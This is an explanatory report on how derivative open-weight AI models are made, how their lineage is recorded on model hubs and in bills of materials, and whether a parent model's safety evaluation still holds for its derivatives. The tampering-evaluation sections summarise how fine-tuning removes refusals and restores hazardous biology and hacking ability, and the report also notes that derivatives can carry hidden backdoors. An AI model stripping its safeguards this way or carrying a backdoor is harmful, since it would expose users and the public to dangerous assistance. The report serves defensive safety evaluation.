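# Tracking the lineage and safety evidence of derivative open-weight AI models

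## Open-weight models, hubs and how derivatives are made

A modern AI model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, its weights. The developer starts from random values and adjusts them over many small training steps until the model predicts its training data well. A short program then uses the weights to compute an output from any input, so the weights largely determine what the model does. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each.

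Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. Releasing the weights does not by itself make a model fully open source. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the training-data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. An outsider therefore usually cannot rebuild an open-weight model from scratch, but can change the finished weights.

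People share the results on model hubs, sites that host model files for download. Hugging Face runs the largest. Each model there has a repository with its weight files, settings and tags, and often a descriptive page called a model card. One of the tags can name the model it came from. A derivative is a model made by changing, combining or converting existing weights. Its parent is the model it came from directly, and the base model is the one at the root of the family.

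Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on some of these models. They count how often the model refuses harmful requests, measure dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, or search for behaviour that appears only under a hidden trigger. Each result comes from one set of weights run with particular settings. It is an open question whether the result still holds after other people change the weights, and what anyone would need to know about the change to tell.

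Unchanged copies of a weight file are easy to identify. A cryptographic digest such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If two weight files have the same digest, they are for all practical purposes identical, so a test of one also applies to the other's weights. Different digests show only that the files differ, and can't distinguish harmless repackaging from deliberate sabotage.

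### Ways of making a derivative

Write W for a matrix of weights in the parent and W′ for the same matrix in the derivative.

Full fine-tuning is further training on new data. At each step, the training program computes the model's error L on a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it: W ← W − η∇L(W), where η sets the size of the step. The final weights are W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change to the original weights W and may affect every one of them. The formula doesn't limit the size of ΔW, and the term "fine-tuning" covers both ten steps on a hundred examples and a month of training on billions of words.

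A low-rank adapter achieves something similar with far fewer numbers. The developer freezes W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that W′ = W + BA, up to a scale factor. (After this paragraph, B means a base model.) If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, holds 65,536. The developer can upload only the two small matrices, and anyone who wants to use them must then fetch the parent and add the product to it. The developer can also do the addition first and upload W′ whole, in the same form as a full fine-tune.

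Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The converter picks a step size s for a small block of weights, divides each weight w by s and rounds to the nearest whole number, q = round(w/s). To run the model, the software restores the weight as s times q. The error is at most s/2, provided that q fits within the format's range and is not clipped. Four bits give sixteen possible values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, a step of 0.1 covers the block, and a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2 and restored as 0.2. With eight bits, the step could be about eighteen times finer. Four-bit quantization shrinks the 54-gigabyte model to about 14 gigabytes. Some converters also run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its outputs least, so two files both labeled "4-bit" can hold different numbers.

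Merging combines several models by arithmetic on their weights, usually without further training. If W₁, W₂ and so on are fine-tunes of one base B, the common recipe is W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B), which multiplies each fine-tune's changes by a chosen factor λᵢ and adds them all to the base. When the factors sum to one, B cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tunes. Variants discard some of the changes before adding them. DARE, for example, drops a random share, often 90%, and scales up the rest to compensate. The models must have the same shape, and merging rarely produces anything usable unless they also share an ancestor.

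Pruning removes weights. The simplest form multiplies W entry by entry with a mask of zeros and ones, while coarser forms delete whole layers. Developers commonly retrain a pruned model to recover lost performance, which makes the result a fine-tune as well.

Format conversion saves a model's weights in a format that other software can read. Ideally the weights keep their values (W′ = W), and only the file's layout and digest change. In practice, converters often switch to a number format with a different range, and they may also rewrite the template that turns a conversation into model input. Many conversions to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, also quantize the model.

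Distillation differs from all of these methods because no weights pass from one model to the other. The developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, either by matching the teacher's probabilities for the next word or by using text the teacher generated as training data. The second method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. A distilled model is therefore not a derivative of its teacher in the sense used here, but it is usually a derivative of another model, because the student seldom starts from random weights. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small Qwen model on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A full account of its origins needs to list the Qwen model as the source of its starting weights and DeepSeek-R1 as the source of its training data.

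These operations move the weights by very different amounts. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between models as an angle, which is 0 for identical models and close to 1.57 for unrelated ones. In small Qwen and Llama models, a hundred steps of fine-tuning gave a distance of 0.018 and 8-bit quantization gave 0.020. An even merge of two Qwen models was about 0.145 from each parent. Quantizing to 4 bits gave 0.258, deleting four of 28 layers 0.388, and quantizing to 3 bits 0.528. Across 59 pairs of models related by fine-tuning, the median was 0.141. By this measure, a 4-bit version is further from its original than a typical fine-tune is, although quantized files are commonly treated as the same model. This comparison is tentative because each quantization figure comes from a single pair of models. Rounding errors also have no particular direction, whereas training moves the weights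 toward a goal, so equal distances need not mean equal changes in behaviour.

### How many there are, and who uses them

Ritch cites a count of 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) had retrieved records for 2,556,240 models on 3 February that year for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, so the hub grew by roughly 2,400 models a day between the two dates.

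Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives of any model family. In an August 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The Qwen count grew by about 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that it had passed 170,000 by 1 December.

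Alibaba's own figure is much higher, at more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Some of the additional derivatives may be hosted outside the hub, since Alibaba runs its own distribution platform, as TNW noted in *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Any count also depends on what qualifies as a derivative, which may explain another part of the gap. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

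Most of these files have almost no users. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, cites the August report's findings that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The problem is therefore smaller than the total of three million models suggests, although 1.5% of the hub is still about 44,000 repositories.

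Heavily used files are often modified copies of the original models. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the largest share of downloads was lmstudio-community, which publishes converted copies of other developers' models for a desktop program. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary of the August report, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop may well be using a file that Alibaba didn't make or test.

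### The shape of a family

A lineage graph shows each model as a point and each derivation as an arrow from parent to child. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the same model, since no model descends from itself. If no models have been merged, each model has at most one parent and the graph is a tree.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which models derive from which across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct derivatives, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, and one has far more descendants than the other.

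The whole hub is similarly lopsided. Wei and colleagues linked 685,139 models into a lineage network using the parents that uploaders declared, though many declare none. The network contains 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some models fall into two categories. Of the roughly 624,000 models that have a parent, only 29,286, about 5%, have a child. Every chain of two or more derivations passes through one of these, so an evaluator who tested all 29,286 would have tested at least one direct parent of every derivative of a derivative. That is a large job, but a much smaller one than testing the descendants.

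Merges complicate lineage out of proportion to their number. The largest connected group in the network holds 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the total, and includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and a Qwen model, which three companies trained separately. They are in one group only because some later models have parents in more than one line. Not every declared merge is an average of weights. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, has both an image encoder from Google and a Qwen language model among its parents. The developers joined these two as parts of a larger system. The formula above cannot apply to them because they have different shapes.

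### A small family

A family of five models is enough to show the difficulty. A laboratory releases a base model, B, with a thorough safety evaluation. A company fine-tunes B on medical questions and uploads the result as F1, and a hobbyist fine-tunes B on code and uploads F2. Someone else merges the two with equal factors to make M = B + ½(F1 − B) + ½(F2 − B), which is the average of F1 and F2. Another user quantizes M to 4 bits and uploads it as Q, which is the version people download because it fits on a laptop.

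Only B has a safety result. Q was made from B through two fine-tunings, a merge and a rounding, and every weight in Q may differ from its counterpart in B. Each fine-tuning may have weakened B's refusals, even though neither developer intended this.

Testing F1 and F2 as well would help, but M could still fail when they pass. For example, suppose a toy network has two weights and multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. If B has the weights (0, 0), F1 has (2, 0) and F2 has (0, 2), all three output zero for every input. Their merge M has the weights (1, 1) and outputs the input unchanged. If any output other than zero counted as harmful, B, F1 and F2 would all pass and M would fail. Real merges have usually resembled their parents much more closely than this, but the formula does not guarantee it, so someone has to check the resemblance for the particular property at stake.

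Rounding adds further uncertainty because it can erase or enlarge the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in B and 0.51 in M. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 makes it 0.50 in Q, erasing the change from fine-tuning. Another weight is 0.24 in B and 0.28 in M. It becomes 0.30 in Q, so the change grows by half. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the erased changes encoded medical knowledge or a tendency to refuse requests.

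A widely used Q should itself be tested. But about 200 new Qwen derivatives appear every day, and most will never be evaluated individually. For those, the evidence consists of B's result and whatever someone can establish about the steps between B and Q.

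## When a parent's safety evidence could cover a derivative

Suppose testers find that the base model B refuses requests for help with weapons. To conclude that a derivative of B refuses them too, one needs an argument with six premises:

1. The testers ran exactly the file that counts as the parent.
2. The derivative descends from that file.
3. Someone knows what changed between the two.
4. The tested property survives changes of that kind.
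5. Nothing discovered since undermines the result.
6. People use the derivative under conditions comparable to those of the test, with a similar system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), chat template, filters and tools.

If all six hold, the test supports the same conclusion about the derivative as about the parent. If any is false, the derivative may still be safe, but the parent's result is no longer a good reason to think so.

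Small doubts about the premises add up. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise can be only about 74% sure that all six hold if they are independent (0.95⁶), and only 70% sure in the least favourable case. A long ancestry lowers confidence further because the premises about descent, change and survival have to hold at every step. For Q, the 4-bit model in the small family above, that means every step back to B.

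### How the argument fails

A developer that tests its own model may still not test the exact file it publishes. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues measured how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They tested a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended, and they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released version. They judged the two copies to have similar capabilities, which is plausible. But the copies' digests would differ, and an outsider has only the developer's judgement to connect them.

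The same researchers tested a system whose parent model was uncertain. To estimate how well DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, would do with a web browser, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool, as a stand-in. They linked the two because a press article and two social-media posts implied that the tool ran on R1. If it ran on some other model, its scores are not evidence of how R1 would perform.

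Even if the tool did run on R1, the researchers did not know what Perplexity had changed. If the company had only connected R1 to a browser, the weights were unchanged and evidence about them would apply directly. If it had trained R1 further, any of the weights could have changed.

The hardest premise to establish is that the property survives the change, because record keeping alone can't settle it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of limiting a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Filtering leaves the relevant texts out of the training data, while circuit breaking disrupts a finished model's internal processing of the topic. Both kinds of model did about equally well on the initial safety tests. After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats, the filtered models still lacked this knowledge, but circuit breaking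 quickly stopped working. A record of each parent's test score and later training would not have been enough to predict this difference.

Safety evidence is sometimes wrong because the test was flawed. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study and recommended extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The correction made the models look less capable, which was reassuring. If the earlier version had underestimated performance instead, every derivative relying on the old result would have looked safer than it was, even though no file had changed.

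Finally, a parent's safety evidence may not cover the same weights run under different conditions. A result for a model tested behind a filter does not cover that model without the filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. The card also describes a custom chat format that marks which text comes from the operator and which from the user. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize the operator's instructions when the two conflict, and someone who runs the same weights with a different template may remove the markers that training relied on.

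### Behaviour, capability and hidden behaviour

How well a safety result still holds after a model is changed also depends on what the result measures. A refusal rate describes what a model usually does with a particular mix of prompts. OpenAI found that between 97.9% and 99.3% of gpt-oss-120b's responses to known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, were acceptable under its policies. Wallace and colleagues then brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero with one further stage of training, and found that this need not reduce its general ability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode refusals, even when nobody intends it.

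A limit on capability is a claim about the most a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. Such a claim can be more likely to hold for a derivative, because a model that has never learned something needs to acquire it from somewhere. But a low score does not by itself establish a limit. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the approximate expert baseline was 20%. After adversarial fine-tuning, it scored above that baseline. Anyone who took the zero to mean that the model lacked the knowledge would have badly underestimated what a derivative could do.

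Evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour is weaker still, since the claim covers every possible input. If 10,000 random prompts produce no bad response, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad responses to prompts of that kind is below about 0.03%. This does not rule out a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase, because random prompts would almost never contain that phrase. A derivative's maker can also add a backdoor that the parent never had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the long supply chains of open-weight models give more people the opportunity to add one.

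O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference between behaviour and knowledge also explains why data filtering durably kept scientific knowledge out of their models but did not durably prevent toxicity when other researchers filtered out toxic text. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a tendency to be rude or compliant does not depend on any particular document. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

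### Defects and clean results

Most derivations leave much of the parent model intact and are likely to pass on its faults, so a defect in the parent is a good reason to check its descendants. Derivation can also introduce new faults that no test of the parent could have found, so a clean result on the parent does not show that its descendants are free of faults.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each derivation preserves an existing defect 80% of the time and creates one 5% of the time where there was none. A model three derivations away from a defective ancestor then has about a 54% chance of having the defect, compared with about 12% if the ancestor was clean. Even at that distance, the defect report is well worth acting on, but the clean result has lost much of its value because the risk is no longer zero. An unnecessary check wastes some computing time, while unwarranted confidence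 may put a faulty model into use.

### Tampering evaluations

A developer can try to produce the most dangerous derivatives of its own model before anyone else does, instead of testing derivatives one by one. In a tampering evaluation, testers modify the weights to make a model as dangerous as they can, then measure the result. Let c(W) be the score of a model with weights W on a dangerous-capability test, T the score at which the capability becomes worrying, and S the set of modifications someone could make within a given budget. If c(m(W)) stays below T for every modification m in S, every derivative made within that budget also scores below T, and nobody needs to know which modification produced it.

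In practice, testers try a few modifications and report the highest score, which may be below the true maximum. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call such results a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving upper bounds on what others could extract from the weights, but this holds only for people who are no better at tampering than the testers were, so the value of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

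In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained one version further for biology with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

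The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above the stand-in for DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error. Every model scored 0% in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Other methods of drawing out hacking ability added no more than four points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

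Outsiders cannot easily judge how reassuring that is. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR found that the company had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. But OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High, so in the notation above, the public has estimates of c but not the value of T. OpenAI told METR that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them.

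*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could make a parent model whose derivatives would still lack dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given the best existing post-training safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

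This is the best evidence so far that a property of a parent can survive in its descendants, although it comes from small models and multiple-choice questions. The attack also took only about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The result may also depend on how a developer filters the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model for which those datasets were not halved.

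Both studies date from August 2025, and few developers have done similar work since. The clearest example from 2026 comes from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and that these versions gave no help with weapons or hacking tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The post gives no scores or training budget. Because the fine-tuning it describes removed refusals without trying to teach the models new dangerous skills, the results are good evidence about "uncensored" copies of Inkling but much weaker evidence about a descendant that someone trains on virology.

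### Whether worst-case testing makes lineage records unnecessary

A good tampering evaluation reduces the need to record how each derivative of a model was made, but does not remove it. If a million-dollar attack cannot make any descendant of the model dangerous, whoever assesses a derivative no longer needs to know exactly what changed. They need to know only that the change stayed within that budget, which is easier to establish. The result also does not depend on refusals or filters, because the testers have already assumed that attackers will remove them.

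But someone still has to establish that a given file descends from the tested model and that the total effort behind it stayed within the budget. METR notes that the gpt-oss study did not cover cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and releasing the new weights for others to build on. Smaller efforts can also add up. If five developers in a row each spend $500,000 on fine-tuning, none exceeds a million dollars, but the last model has had $2.5 million of additional training. Only a record of the whole chain would reveal this. The budget can also become outdated. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in April 2026. An attacker with access to a model that strong might generate better training data than OpenAI's researchers had in 2025, though gpt-oss did not improve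 when those researchers trained it on a stronger model's hacking solutions.

A budget describes merging poorly, because merging takes almost no compute yet can bring in abilities that another developer spent heavily to build. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning, and have not yet studied merging, quantization or distillation as attacks on models designed to resist tampering. Tools can supply missing knowledge without any change to the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The gpt-oss study included web browsing, so its result at least partly covers that tool.

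Worst-case tests also provide little evidence about accidents. A model can be too weak to help build a weapon and still give dangerous advice about medicines. The gpt-oss study's conclusion applies equally to every fine-tune within its budget, including one that has lost its refusals by mistake, so the study would not help a hospital choose between two such fine-tunes.

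## Declared parentage and bills of materials

Two of the six premises concern a model's history. The derivative must descend from the tested model, and someone must know what changed between the two. For most models on Hugging Face, the only public evidence for either premise is what the uploader wrote.

### Declaring a parent on Hugging Face

A model card is a text file that begins with a block of structured metadata. The *Model Cards* page of Hugging Face's hub documentation explains how to declare a parent in that block. The uploader enters the name of one repository, or several for a merge, in the base_model field. The hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, but the uploader can also set the relation by hand. The hub then shows the link on the model's page and lets users search for everything derived from a given parent. Other fields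 hold the training datasets, the licence and evaluation results.

In the small family above, Q's uploader would enter M as the parent and "quantized" as the relation. M's uploader would list F1 and F2, whose uploaders would each name B. Each entry covers only one step, so blanks further up can break the path from Q back to B. Q's uploader might also reasonably, but mistakenly, take the field name "base model" to mean B and enter that. Q would then look like a direct quantization of a thoroughly tested model, with no sign of the two fine-tunings and the merge.

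All of this is voluntary. Hugging Face's course for developers recommends writing a card but does not require one. The documentation describes no check of a declared parent against the weights, so a false entry looks the same as a true one. The field identifies the parent by repository name, without a digest or version. If M's owner replaces its weights, Q's entry will point to a file that Q was not made from. Other people can propose corrections. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, the Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed filling in the field on another user's model, and that user accepted.

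The four relations do not cover every way of making a derivative. Pruning and plain format conversion have no relation of their own, and the field has no place for a distillation teacher. The uploader of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B can declare its Qwen parent but not its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 ways in which a model can depend on earlier models and data. One of them, model adaptation, covers all four of the hub's relations. The others include using another model to generate training data, using it to filter data, and training on its ratings. The researchers traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. Faults can also pass through these dependencies. The paper cites Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, which says that an initial version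 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them. Even a complete record of which models' weights a model was derived from would not show the source of such a fault.

### How many models declare a parent

Published figures on documentation vary widely, partly because researchers counted different things. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on the hub had a named parent, fewer than 15% had a reported accuracy and only 8% had licence details. Over 60% had no documentation at all. Laufer and colleagues, however, found cards for 67.04% of the models they mapped, so only about a third lacked one.

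An earlier paper that Horwitz and colleagues cite probably explains the difference. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 36% had no card. They used a language model to read the remaining cards and found that many contained nothing useful about the model's origins. In total, about 60% of the models had either no card or an uninformative one.

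That left about 330,000 models with informative cards. The researchers read a random sample of 500 cards and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, since many named only the root of the family. At most about a fifth of all models therefore had a documented parent. This figure matters most for safety evidence, because a card that names only the root leaves out all the changes in between.

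More recent data show the same pattern. Wei and colleagues found that 24% of the hub's models had a declared parent in February 2026. librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool hosted on the hub, gives a higher share, 37.61%, but its snapshot covers fewer than 900,000 models and was taken when the hub was about a third of its February 2026 size.

None of these percentages measures how many uploaders of derivatives fail to declare a parent, because a model trained from random weights has no parent to declare, and nobody knows how many of the blank fields belong to such models. The percentages also give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with a million downloads. The share of downloads that goes to models with a complete declared ancestry would be a better measure of the risk.

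Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues compared parents and children that both had model cards and found that the parent's card was about twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Automatic generation may improve lineage records, because training software can fill in the model it loaded more reliably than a person working from memory. However, the software can't determine what the developer was trying to achieve or which uses would be unwise.

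A child model's metadata, including its licence, can differ from its parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000 pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. When derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence changed licence, they most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, while Apache-2.0 and MIT have no such terms.

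A changed licence label doesn't prove a breach, since the parent's owner may have given permission. But anyone who relies on the derivative's label may never learn about the original restrictions. The hub holds both licences in structured fields, so a program could flag every mismatch. So many mismatches remain, however, that uploaders' entries seem to get little scrutiny even where checking would be easy.

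Horwitz and colleagues argue that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail". They compare it to commenting code, which everyone recommends and few people do, and point out that a new rule would not help with the millions of models already online. The point about existing models is hard to dispute. The comparison to commenting code is weaker, because software can record much of a model's history without any effort from the developer, and a hub could limit a requirement to the 1.5% of repositories that receive almost all downloads.

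Their alternative is to infer the missing values. One method gives a model the most common value among its siblings. It got the type of relation right in 80% of cases and the licence in 85%. That accuracy is good enough for mapping the hub, but a safety assessor is often looking for the one model that differs from its siblings.

### Building a graph from what people wrote

In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) tried to recover more links from the hub's existing text. They first collected structured metadata through the hub's API. Where a model's links were missing, they followed the hub's lists of each parent's derivatives from model to model. They also used name-recognition software to find phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" in the cards. The same graph records which datasets are subsets or revised versions of others, and which models were trained on them.

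As of 30 June 2025, the graph contained 334,020 models, 68,634 datasets and 462,524 links. Someone who finds a defect in a model can follow the links forward to list its known descendants. Following them backward gives the model's ancestors and their training data. The hub gained 80,703 models in three weeks that summer, so the researchers update the graph daily.

The method can find only what someone wrote down. Rahman and colleagues counted about 550,000 models with no metadata beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 more that were empty. They also state that only 2.79% of models provide a "model tree". Their graph includes more than 300,000 derivatives, about 17% of the hub, so "model tree" must mean something much narrower than a declared parent. A program that reads card text may also record a model as a parent when the card mentions it only for comparison.

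### Bills of materials

Software companies have a similar problem with the code they reuse, and their standard tool for dealing with it is the software bill of materials. This document lists a product's components, usually with the version, supplier and licence of each, and shows which components depend on which others. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) traces its formal definition to a US government agency in 2018. When someone finds a flaw in version 2.3 of a library, a company can search its lists for that version instead of inspecting every product.

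*Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) extends the bill of materials to algorithms and data collection methods, among other things. It uses SPDX, a format developed as a Linux Foundation project. The main alternative is CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP.

SPDX divides its vocabulary into nine profiles, and only the core profile is mandatory. The optional AI and dataset profiles cover most of what a model card contains. A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group gives a sentiment classifier's version, download location, energy use, number of training passes and accuracy score. Typed links in SPDX, such as trainedOn and testedOn, connect a model to its datasets. SPDX's *Object Property* page for an older version of the format already includes links for ancestors and descendants.

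SPDX is less precise about how a child differs from its parent. According to SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page, a description of fine-tuning goes into a free-text field. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that known limitations also share one optional text field. A program can follow a link from Q to M, but it would have to interpret a sentence to determine that the change was a quantization.

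CycloneDX handles descent more explicitly. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) describes a model as a component with a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors, each of which can have its own bill of materials. The guide recommends recording fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters this way. An identifier can point to one saved state of a repository or to a single file within it, so it can distinguish between quantizations of the same model in the same repository. The format also has fields for datasets, test metrics, limitations and prompt templates.

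Even the guide's own example lacks this precision. It describes a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct adapted by the company Unsloth. It gives the parent's repository name but no version, so a reader would know which model Unsloth started from but not which file. The example records how Unsloth changed the model only in a free-text description.

Both formats are still changing. In January, SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1, for testing only, and warned that some features might be dropped. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the candidate updates the AI and dataset profiles and increases the number of link types from 59 to 76, and that a second candidate will follow. The SPDX features described above come from version 3.0.1 and earlier.

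CycloneDX has covered AI models since 2023. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 an international standard. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced the next version for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Version 2.0 will attach an author, a method, evidence and a level of confidence to each conclusion in a document. A supplier and an independent auditor could then record conflicting findings side by side.

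### Passing integrity along the graph

Safronov and colleagues mainly object that existing formats require readers to take the contents on trust. Under their proposal, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), developers sign and version every dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights, and each record includes digests of the things it depends on. If someone alters a dataset after training, its digest no longer matches the one in the model's record. If a training library turns out to have a security flaw, a program can follow the links between records to find every model trained with it.

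Safronov and colleagues' comparison of TAIBOM with other formats is somewhat unfair to SPDX. SPDX 3.0.1 has separate links for training data and test data, although they write that it cannot distinguish the two. CycloneDX also allows people to sign documents, so TAIBOM's real contribution is to make digests and signatures compulsory at every step. TAIBOM is less developed for derivatives. Its data model describes training as turning datasets and code into weights, with no specific place for a parent model. It could probably accommodate one, because it treats weights as a kind of data.

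Integrity can pass along a chain because it is a property of each record. If every file from B to Q matches its signed digest, nobody has tampered with the files since their makers signed them. Q may still be unsafe even if B is safe, because the fine-tunings and the merge changed the model, although these changes were openly made and correctly signed. Safronov and colleagues likewise warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure". They leave open how to withdraw a signed statement after someone discovers that a component was compromised.

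### A record for Q

The table below lists what a full record for Q would contain. "Extension" means that the formats have no dedicated field, so users would need to agree on the name and meaning of a custom one.

| Field | Entry for Q | Do the formats have a place for it? | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Repository, version and digest of Q | Yes | Anyone who downloads Q |
| Parent | M, with its version and digest | Yes | Q's uploader |
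| Kind of change | Quantization | As free text; a fixed term needs an extension | Q's uploader |
| Quantization settings | 4 bits, block size, converter and its version, any sample text used | Partly; agreed names need an extension | The file reveals the bits; Q's uploader knows the rest |
| Parents of M | F1 and F2, with digests | Yes | M's uploader |
| Merge recipe | B plus half of each fine-tune's changes | Extension | M's uploader |
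| Parent of F1 and F2 | B, with its digest | Yes | Uploaders of F1 and F2 |
| Training data | Medical questions for F1, code for F2 | Yes | Uploaders of F1 and F2 |
| Training effort | Steps and computing cost of each fine-tuning | Steps and energy, yes; a total for the whole chain needs an extension | Uploaders of F1 and F2 |
| Chat template | Template in Q, and whether it matches B's | Template, yes; the comparison needs an extension | Anyone with both files |
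| Licence | Terms declared for Q and each ancestor | Yes | Anyone, if the uploaders declared them |
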